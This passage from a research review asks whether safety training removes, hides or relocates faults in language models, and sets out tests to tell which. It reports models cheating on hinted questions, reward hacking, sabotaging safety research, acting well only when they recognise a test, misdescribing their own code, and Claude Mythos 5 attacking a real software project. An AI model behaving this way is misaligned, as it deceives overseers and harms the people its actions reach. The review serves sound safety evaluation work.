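In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation more directly in GPT-2 and three larger models. In each model before DPO, they set the 256 most toxic components to the activity they had after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked by making these components less active, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it does under DPO. The intervention produced only 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and 2.5% in Gemma.

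The rest came from small shifts across all the components of this kind. About half of them moved the output towards toxicity and half moved it away, for a modest net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied the shifts of all the components that reduced toxicity, they reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model. The toxic components stay in the network, but developers can't tell whether such a fix still works by watching only a few of them.

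### Two faults made on purpose

It is hard to study how well a fault has been suppressed when nobody knows exactly how the model acquired it. Researchers therefore use model organisms, models deliberately trained to show one fault. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, built two kinds, mainly from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

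The narrow organism cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a hint. The hint might be a line of grading code or a claim that a Stanford professor chose option E, and it always points to a wrong answer. The researchers trained the model on 2,000 questions, 80% of them with hints. The example answers to the hinted questions contain reasoning that mentions the hint, states a decision to follow it and then continues as if solving the problem.

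The cheating test used 200 new questions, each asked with and without a hint. The cheating rate is the share of questions the model gets right without the hint but answers with the planted option with it. The rate was 70.3% for the organism, but already 26.1% for the original model.

The broad organism has no such trigger. It shows emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley et al. discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. According to Dubiński et al., the models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. He et al. trained GPT-OSS-20B on the same 6,000 coding examples. The model then gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of ordinary questions, for example by suggesting expired medicine to a bored user.

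### How PEARL trains a model to recover

He and colleagues compared several ways of suppressing the two faults:

- **Ordinary fine-tuning** on good answers. For the narrow organism, these were 1,000 questions with misleading hints, each answered with honest reasoning.
- **Prefix fine-tuning**, which adapts Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. It starts from a cut-off bad answer and trains the model on a fixed correction.
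- **GRPO**, a form of reinforcement learning that reinforces answers scoring above the average for their question.
- **Gradient ascent**, the unlearning method described earlier.
- **PEARL**, their own method, short for Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning.

PEARL also uses cut-off bad answers, but the model has to find its own way back from them. For the narrow organism, it works as follows:

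1. The organism writes 50 answers to each training question, and the researchers keep those that cheat.
2. During training, the model answers each question from the beginning and also from two forced openings, which are cheating answers cut off at a random point within the first 256 tokens.
3. The model writes four continuations from each starting point. The correct option earns +1 and the planted one −1, and the researchers discard any other wrong answer.
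4. Training compares each continuation only with others from the same starting point. It adjusts the probabilities of the text the model added, never those of the forced opening.

Comparing answers only with others from the same starting point matters because a partly trained model rarely cheats when it answers from the beginning. Suppose four answers from the beginning all earn +1, while four from a forced opening earn +1, −1, −1 and −1. The model has nothing to learn from the first group because its rewards are all equal. In the second group, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the one answer that recovers from the forced opening gets a weight of 1.5/0.87 = 1.7. If training pooled all eight answers, the average would be 0.25 and the recovery's weight would be only about 0.8, the same as for each successful answer from the beginning.

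### Results for the narrow organism

The table shows cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers tested each suppressed model again after further training, either on the cheating examples that had created the organism or on 6,000 ordinary maths and programming solutions.

| Method | After suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 ordinary examples |
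|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix fine-tuning | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | **2.0%** | **5.8%** | **21.8%** | **4.1%** |

Ordinary fine-tuning at first made the model cheat much less than the original ever had. But training on 2,000 cheating examples, only about 16 steps at the batch size used, raised its cheating rate to 35.5%. PEARL's cheating rate started lower and rose less. PEARL also kept the highest accuracy, with and without hints.

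After the ordinary examples, the rates roughly doubled for all three methods tested. PEARL's advantage at that point came mostly from its lower starting rate of 2.0%. That is only about two questions per test, though the figures average three runs.

Some of PEARL's advantage may also come from generating more answers during training, up to three times as many per question as GRPO. When He and colleagues doubled GRPO's answers from four to eight, without any forced openings, its cheating rate after 2,000 examples was "over 20%". If the rate was only slightly above 20%, the additional answers explain most of the gap between the two methods on this organism.

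The ranking was different for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Its cheating rate was 3.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6% after PEARL. After 500 cheating examples, both rates were about 7.5%, but after 2,000 the rate was much lower with ordinary fine-tuning. He and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning benefited from examples aimed directly at the hints. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of examples didn't help in this way on GPT-OSS-20B.

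The Qwen3-4B results also show why a low cheating rate isn't enough. After gradient ascent, the model cheated only 0.6% of the time, but it answered only 0.7% of hinted questions correctly. GRPO without prior fine-tuning failed, leaving cheating at 74.8%. The model almost never answered a hinted question honestly, so GRPO had almost no honest answers to reinforce. PEARL avoided this problem even without the fine-tuning.

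He and colleagues also checked whether the cheating had only moved into the reasoning. In the organism, the reasoning behind 33% of correct final answers pointed to the planted option. After suppression, this fell to at most 7% for every method, though the check covered only 30 questions.

### The missing control

The increase from 5.9% to 35.5% may be a hidden habit coming back, but confirming that would require training a model that had never been the organism on the same 2,000 examples. The original GPT-OSS-20B already cheated 26.1% of the time, and after that training it might well have passed 35.5%. The tabulated results for the narrow organism include no such control, so they show which method holds up best but not whether any method removed the habit.

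There is a partial control for the broad organism. Its fault has no trigger to target, so the researchers suppressed it with 500 general safety questions and model-written answers. For GRPO and PEARL, which both started from a short round of ordinary fine-tuning, they used a language model's alignment score as the reward. They then trained each model on insecure code again. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

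| Model | Before insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never the organism | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Prefix fine-tuning | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | **1.0%** | **1.2%** | **1.7%** |

All four suppressed models became misaligned more slowly than the original, so on the simplest reading of the test for removal, even ordinary fine-tuning passed. But the original model never had the suppression training, which may make any model slower to pick up this fault, whether or not it had the fault before. A fair control would be the original model with the same suppression training. If the control also stayed below 2% after PEARL, the PEARL-treated organism's resistance would be little evidence that its fault was gone. If the control resisted better than the treated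 organism, some of the organism's fault had probably survived.

PEARL's lead is more convincing here than on the narrow organism. With the same number of answers per question and no preliminary fine-tuning for either method, GRPO reached 1.50% after 18,000 examples while PEARL stayed at 0.12%, or about 12 answers out of 800 compared with one. PEARL also stayed well ahead of the other methods under three different judges and on 48 new questions. Training on ordinary maths and programming solutions didn't bring the fault back for any method tested.

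### Misalignment that persists outside chat

He and colleagues tested the broad organism with open-ended questions like those a user might type into a chatbot. A model can do well on these and still misbehave elsewhere, as MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in an Anthropic study in November 2025. They used reinforcement learning to train a model in real coding environments from Claude's training, and it learned to exploit loopholes in them. It also became misaligned more broadly, in ways such as sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users.

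Anthropic then gave the model standard safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original effect remained on agentic tasks, in which the model acts over many steps.

This is relocation by context. The safety training rewarded good behaviour in conversations, and a model can get that reward by behaving well only when the input looks like a conversation. Nothing in the training penalised sabotage in a coding task. Some of the benefit still carried over, since the training removed at least 30% of the effect even in the worst case. Anthropic also found that more varied safety training worked, which fits this explanation. A model might also behave better in chat tests because it detects that they are tests, which the next section covers.

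Dubiński and colleagues tested the idea in smaller experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. On ordinary questions, misaligned answers almost disappeared. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, but the rate was still only 0.41%, concentrated in two of the eight questions.

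Mixing the two kinds of data from the start made the effect far stronger. After training on 90% insecure code and 10% chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions but 25.0% of those in the Python format. The cue can also be a topic. Another model was trained on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

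Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad examples shifts a model's behaviour everywhere and also teaches it a separate tendency tied to features of those examples, such as code or fish. Chat data counteracts the general shift but provides little training signal to change the second tendency. The researchers knew which cues to try because they had chosen the bad data, but developers who don't know where a fault came from would have to guess.

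### How well the effect has held up

Attempts to reproduce the misalignment itself have had mixed results. *Shallow Beliefs* found it in Llama-3.3-70B, where only the runs that learned to hack coding tests became more misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, published a replication in March 2026, but one reader pointed out that its misalignment rates were low on every test except one, in which the model can frame a colleague for breaking the law. Yudelson and Ivanov's hacking models showed almost no wider misbehaviour. The link between hacking and misalignment probably depends on the model and on how it learns to hack.

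*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to prevent the misalignment. Before reinforcement learning, the models read roughly 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. They then described hacking favourably, even when challenged. This should have helped if the misalignment arises because a model associates hacking with being bad. But after learning to hack, these models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the misalignment measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not read the documents. The documents changed what the models said about hacking but did not break the association, and may have strengthened it.

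Evidence that a little good data can repair a misaligned model has also weakened. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. They tested only one model, but the check is easy enough that anyone who repairs a model with new examples should match their length and style to the bad ones before trusting the result.

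## Testing whether a problem was removed, hidden or relocated

When a repaired model stops showing a fault, developers need several tests to find out whether the repair removed, hid or relocated it, because a test that catches hiding can miss relocation, and the reverse. A sensible order is:

1. **Measure the harm itself.** Count the outcome that developers want to prevent, whatever route leads to it. A low count rules out relocation to another route in the situations sampled.
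2. **Test new forms and new situations.** Change the wording, the format and the kind of task. A low count here rules out relocation to those situations.
3. **Probe the model's internal activity.** Fit linear and nonlinear predictors and compare them with controls. A score no better than the controls' rules out any trace that those predictors can read.
4. **Reactivate the fault.** Train some copies on related data and others on unrelated data, alongside a comparable model that never had the fault. If the fault returns no faster than the comparable model learns it, this rules out a hidden solution that the training can reach.
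5. **Resume the original training.** Put copies back under the reward that produced the fault and search again for substitutes. A clean result rules out substitutes that this much training would find.

The last two steps change the weights, so developers should run them only on copies.

### Measuring the harm in old and new situations

Suppose developers have penalised a coding model for deleting tests. They give the old and new versions the same 1,000 tasks, then run every submission through separate tests the model can't access.

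| Result | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the tests | 400 | 0 |
| Passed the visible tests but failed the separate ones | 430 | 410 |

Deletion has stopped completely, but the harm has fallen by less than 5%. Almost all of it now comes by another route.

The measure also shouldn't depend on the model's own account of its work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer a tempting shortcut and found almost no cheating in most of them. The few cases graders flagged looked like grading errors at first, because the model's descriptions made its solutions sound honest, but the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described.

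To test a model in new situations, developers can borrow a method from car testing. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares a model that behaves well only in tests to the Volkswagen diesels whose software recognised a laboratory emissions test and cut emissions only then. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the higher emissions by measuring them on the road.

Ferrara proposes keeping the task fixed and changing one cue at a time, such as the wording, the system prompt, who the user seems to be, or signs of monitoring. If behaviour changes sharply with one cue and hardly at all with the others, it depends on that cue. Ferrara hasn't yet validated the method in experiments, and it misses any cue that developers don't think to test. For example, few developers would have thought to test fishing trips as a cue for the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisoned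 fish recipes.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose developers run 300 independent trials and find no cases of the fault. If the true rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If the problem never appears in 300 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 cases a day at 10,000 tasks a day. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a case.

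The 1% limit assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader catches every case. If the 300 trials are 30 prompts with ten answers each, and the fault depends mainly on the prompt, the effective number of trials is close to 30 and the limit is nearly 10%. If the grader catches only 60% of cases, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.7%. The limit also applies only to the kinds of task that developers sampled, so 300 trials of bug fixing would put no limit on cheating when the model writes new features.

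In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. But two of the models often refused to engage with the work, and a model has little chance to sabotage a task it refuses. In tests of later models, UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) cautions that its sabotage results come from a limited number of scenarios and that the models may have known they were being tested.

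### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It weakens both behavioural steps, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can pass any number of them and still misbehave in use. The fault has then relocated to situations that don't look like tests. New wording and new tasks don't help if the model recognises those as tests too.

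Whether training removed, hid or relocated a problem is a central question in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, wanted to reduce covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a written set of principles before acting. The principles ban covert actions and require the model to report violations and to refuse openly if it can't comply.

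The tests were well designed for catching relocation. Different researchers built them separately from the training environments, with different methods and for different uses. The 26 evaluations covered more than 180 environments.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

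Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, though a few serious failures remained. In the chats representing real use of ChatGPT, deception only roughly halved. OpenAI warns against comparing these figures directly because it measured them in different ways. It doesn't fully understand why deception fell less in the chats, but one possible reason is that the models were better at recognising the purpose-built tests.

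After the anti-scheming training, the models were more often aware that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about evaluation from a model's written reasoning and let it continue, and rarer when they added such thoughts. So the training probably did some good, but awareness may account for part of the fall in covert actions. Awareness also rose during ordinary reinforcement learning that had nothing to do with scheming, so leaving out the anti-scheming training wouldn't have avoided the problem.

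Tests can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if it recognises that it is being tested. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model recognises 96% of tests and always behaves well in those tests, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.04 × 10% = 0.4%. If it never mistakes ordinary use for a test, its rate there is 10%, which is 25 times the measured rate.

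A model that frequently recognizes evaluations is no longer far-fetched. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than expected, according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings.

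A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure that Anthropic used on the same model. Investigators examined the model's internal activity and counted the transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice. The share was 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Developers need that estimate to correct the rates they measure.

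One method is to tell the model that it is in a test. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2's cheating rate on it fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. Such measurements are expensive, so peralice tried only one added line.

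Developers with access to a model's internals can directly suppress its awareness of being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report of doing this to Claude Opus 4.6. Inhibiting one internal direction linked to recognising tests moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while inhibiting random directions had much smaller effects. The random directions served as a control, since any damage to a model's activity might make it behave worse.

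Editing the written reasoning, as OpenAI did, works only when the model writes its suspicions down. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers who examined a later Anthropic model's internals found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no sign of this in its written reasoning. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to model internals.

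Without such checks, people can interpret the same clean result in opposite ways. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project run by people outside the test. Newer models behaved better when UK AISI and Anthropic examined the incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test.

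A model's suspicion that it is being tested casts much more doubt on a good result than on a bad one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it suspects a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. The researchers found that it also attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

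### Choosing probes and their controls

Probes don't depend on the model's behaviour, so they can reveal a trace that behavioural tests miss. Developers should fit new probes after the repair, because the old ones may measure a direction that the model no longer uses. They should start with a linear probe, then try more flexible ones, such as small neural networks and sets of decision trees. In the earlier example where the concept was the product of two numbers, a linear probe found nothing and a nonlinear one recovered the concept every time. Probing several layers also makes sense, since methods like RMU divert the activity at only a few.

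A probe's score means little without something to compare it with. Suppose a flexible probe predicts whether a coding model is about to tamper with its tests, and is right 60% of the time on a balanced set of examples. At least three comparisons are useful:

- **The model before the repair.** If the same kind of probe scores 95% there, it can detect the fault when it is present. If it scores 60% there too, the test is too weak to tell developers anything.
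- **A model that never had the fault.** If the probe scores 59% on this model, most of its success probably comes from the task itself. For example, tampering may be more common on hard tasks, and any model's activity reflects how hard a task is.
- **Shuffled labels.** If a probe still scores 60% on new examples after training on randomly reassigned labels, something is wrong with the test, such as the same examples appearing in both sets.

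Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) show in *Lost or Hidden?* how much the conclusion depends on the standard of comparison. They studied forgetting in image classifiers that learn one task after another. In one case, accuracy on the first task fell from 93% to 67% after the classifier learned the second. They divided the model's activity into features, each responding to a recurring visual pattern, and checked what had happened to the features that seemed to have vanished.

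Many features reappeared when Filus and colleagues used a linear formula to translate the new activity back into the old form. A simple nonlinear formula recovered little more. They then trained probes to predict the features that hadn't returned, and found that none was completely lost.

That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because a feature counted as lost only if the probe's F1 score was zero, meaning the probe never correctly identified an example. Even random guessing usually does better. The recovery through translation is stronger evidence because it restored individual features as well as accuracy on the old task.

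A probe can mislead by finding a trace that the model can't use, as perhaps happened with the faint signal in the small autoencoder. It can also miss knowledge that is still there, because it reads the model's activations and the knowledge is stored in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes score poorly on models treated with RMU, even though carefully written prompts can still extract the information RMU was meant to remove. When a probe finds nothing, that is therefore a reason to test for reactivation next.

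### Why reactivation needs a never-trained control

Suppose developers fine-tune the repaired coding model on examples of deleting tests, and after 100 steps it deletes them in half its attempts. The old habit may have survived the repair, or the model may have learned it anew, since deleting a file is easy to learn and any capable coding model might pick it up in 100 steps. To find out which, developers need to give the same training to a comparable model that never had the habit and compare the results.

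If the control needs 1,000 steps to learn the habit and the repaired model needs only about 100, some of the old solution probably survived. If the control also needs about 100, the repaired model's quick return to the habit is no evidence of that. Equal speed is consistent with removal but doesn't prove it, because the training may not have reached the part of the network where the habit is stored.

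Repeating each run with different seeds shows how large a difference could arise by chance. If the control takes between 800 and 1,250 steps across five runs, a repaired model that takes 900 isn't noticeably faster. Developers should also try several learning rates and compare each model's fastest recovery, because a learning rate that suits one model may slow the other.

Suppose the repaired model takes 3,000 steps to relearn the habit. As with PEARL, the repair may simply have made the habit harder to train, so developers need a second control that never had the habit but went through the same repair. If that control takes 6,000 steps, the repaired model still has an advantage from having learned the habit before.

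Training both models on unrelated data gives a cleaner comparison. Ordinary programming exercises shouldn't teach the control to delete tests, so if the repaired model starts deleting them after the same exercises, it still had the habit. But this comparison misses hidden solutions that return only after training on related data.

The same runs should include cases where the behaviour would be wrong for some other reason. A model that starts deleting files of every kind may have become careless rather than resumed its old habit.

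### Retraining on some facts to recover others

A never-trained control is often impractical. For facts that a large model learned from its original training data, developers would have to train another large model from scratch without those facts. Deeb and Roger found a way to distinguish recovery from new learning without such a control.

They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had been 1949 instead, the original model's weights would have been slightly different. Once the model has truly unlearned the date, its weights should no longer depend on which year was right. In symbols,

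I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger test it as follows:

1. They collect facts that give no clues about each other, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. They make the model unlearn all of them.
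3. They retrain it on 628 of the facts.
4. They test it on another 157, which the retraining never mentioned.

The 628 facts can't teach the model the other 157, so any correct answers on those 157 beyond guessing must come from what the weights still held. If unlearning mainly taught the model not to answer questions of this kind, retraining on some of them may undo that for all of them. The format also changes, from plain text in unlearning to multiple-choice questions in retraining.

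Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers), mainly on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. To measure recovery, they retrained the unlearned model and the original in the same way, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts by the original's. For facts from the model's original training, this ratio was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning hadn't done much harm to the model's other abilities. Even unlearning strong enough to ruin those abilities often failed to prevent recovery.

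The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovered because it includes lucky guesses. With four options, a model that knows nothing would score about 25%. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned model recovered to 70.4%, the ratio would be 88%, but the attack would still have recovered about 83% of the original's accuracy above guessing (45.4/55).

For one dataset, Deeb and Roger also included a control model that had never been trained on the facts being tested. They invented the names and birth years, so no model could have seen them before. After retraining on some of the birthdays, the control reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones, about six points above chance. Picking the best of many learning rates and stopping times might produce a gain of about that size, so the retraining probably taught the model almost nothing about the held-out birthdays.

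The unlearning results were different for invented birthdays, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, recovery was below 35%, close to what a model with no knowledge would get. After RMU, it remained high. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning is superficial and easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU with its 200 invented authors, make unlearning look better than it is. The same might be true of faults that researchers briefly train into a model organism, though nobody has shown this for behaviour.

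To test whether the attack could detect more selective hiding, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some people's birthdays but still gave others from the same list. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. They expect the attack to fail if a model hides each fact in a different part of the network, because recovering one fact would then not help recover the others.

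Later experiments use the same logic. Yoon and colleagues trained on other authors' names to recover the forgotten ones, and Kodama and colleagues trained on other clauses to recover an erased one, so in both cases the new data didn't contain the answer.

The design doesn't work for skills such as programming or for most habits, including cheating on tests, because nobody can divide them into hundreds of pieces that can't be inferred from each other. For these skills and habits, developers still need a control model that was never trained on them.

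### Resuming the original training

Reactivation tests whether the old solution can return, but not what the model will do when training again rewards the goal that solution served. To find that out, developers need to put copies of the model back into two versions of the original kind of training.

In one version, developers keep the repair in place, such as a penalty for deletion, continue training for at least as long as the original run, and search for new hacks. A reward that climbs well above what honest solutions can earn is an early warning that the model has probably found a substitute. The harm measure from the first step should also show it. An automated attacker like Xiaomi's hack agent can look for routes that the model hasn't yet tried.

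In the other version, researchers reopen the original loophole for both the repaired model and a never-trained control, and record when each starts to use it. If the repaired model still tries the loophole once in a thousand attempts, it will start using it regularly much earlier in training than a control that tries it once in a million. The repaired model may therefore return to the loophole early even though it never used it in 300 ordinary trials.

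The number of runs matters as much as the number of attempts within each run. If hacking takes over in none of ten independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 26% of runs at 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic. Short runs can also mislead, as with Wu and Tang's rebounding models. Developers have to repeat the search for each more capable model.

### Graded claims instead of proof

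No finite set of tests can prove a behaviour absent, because there may always be a trigger that nobody has tried. But each test can support a limited claim, which is enough for many decisions. Three hundred clean trials are evidence that the rate is below about 1% on tasks like those sampled, provided that the model doesn't treat the trials differently from real use. A clean probe result suggests that the predictors tested can't detect the concept at the layers tested. Equal relearning speed suggests that the training tried brings the fault back no faster than it would produce the fault in a model that never had it.

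What developers need to show depends on what other people can do with the model. If users can only send it messages, a hidden behaviour that no realistic message brings out may be acceptable. Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not always require removal. If people can download the weights, developers need reactivation tests, because anyone with the weights can run the training those tests use.

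The table gives verdicts for common patterns of results. "Control" means a comparable model that never had the fault, and a dash means the result wouldn't change the verdict.

| Harm in familiar tasks | Harm in new situations | Probes | Relearning | Resumed training, repair in place | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still high, though the blocked form is gone | – | – | – | – | Relocated to another route |
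| Low | High | – | – | – | Relocated to other situations |
| Low only when the model recognises a test | – | – | – | – | Relocated to ordinary use |
| Low | Low | – | Faster than control | – | Hidden, even if the probes find nothing |
| Low | Low | Better than on control | Same as control | No substitute | Undecided: a trace remains, but the model may be unable to use it |
| Low | Low | Same as on control | Slower than control | No substitute | Undecided until a control has the same repair |
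| Low | Low | Same as on control | Same as control | Substitute appears | Old solution probably removed, but the reward still favours a hack |
| Low | Low | Same as on control | Same as control | No substitute | Consistent with removal, within the situations and training tried |

More than one verdict can apply to the same model. A coding agent that has switched from deleting tests to hard-coding answers may also relearn deletion in a tenth of the time a control model takes. Its developers then need to fix the checker so that it no longer rewards hard-coding, but they shouldn't assume that this fix also removes the tendency to delete tests.
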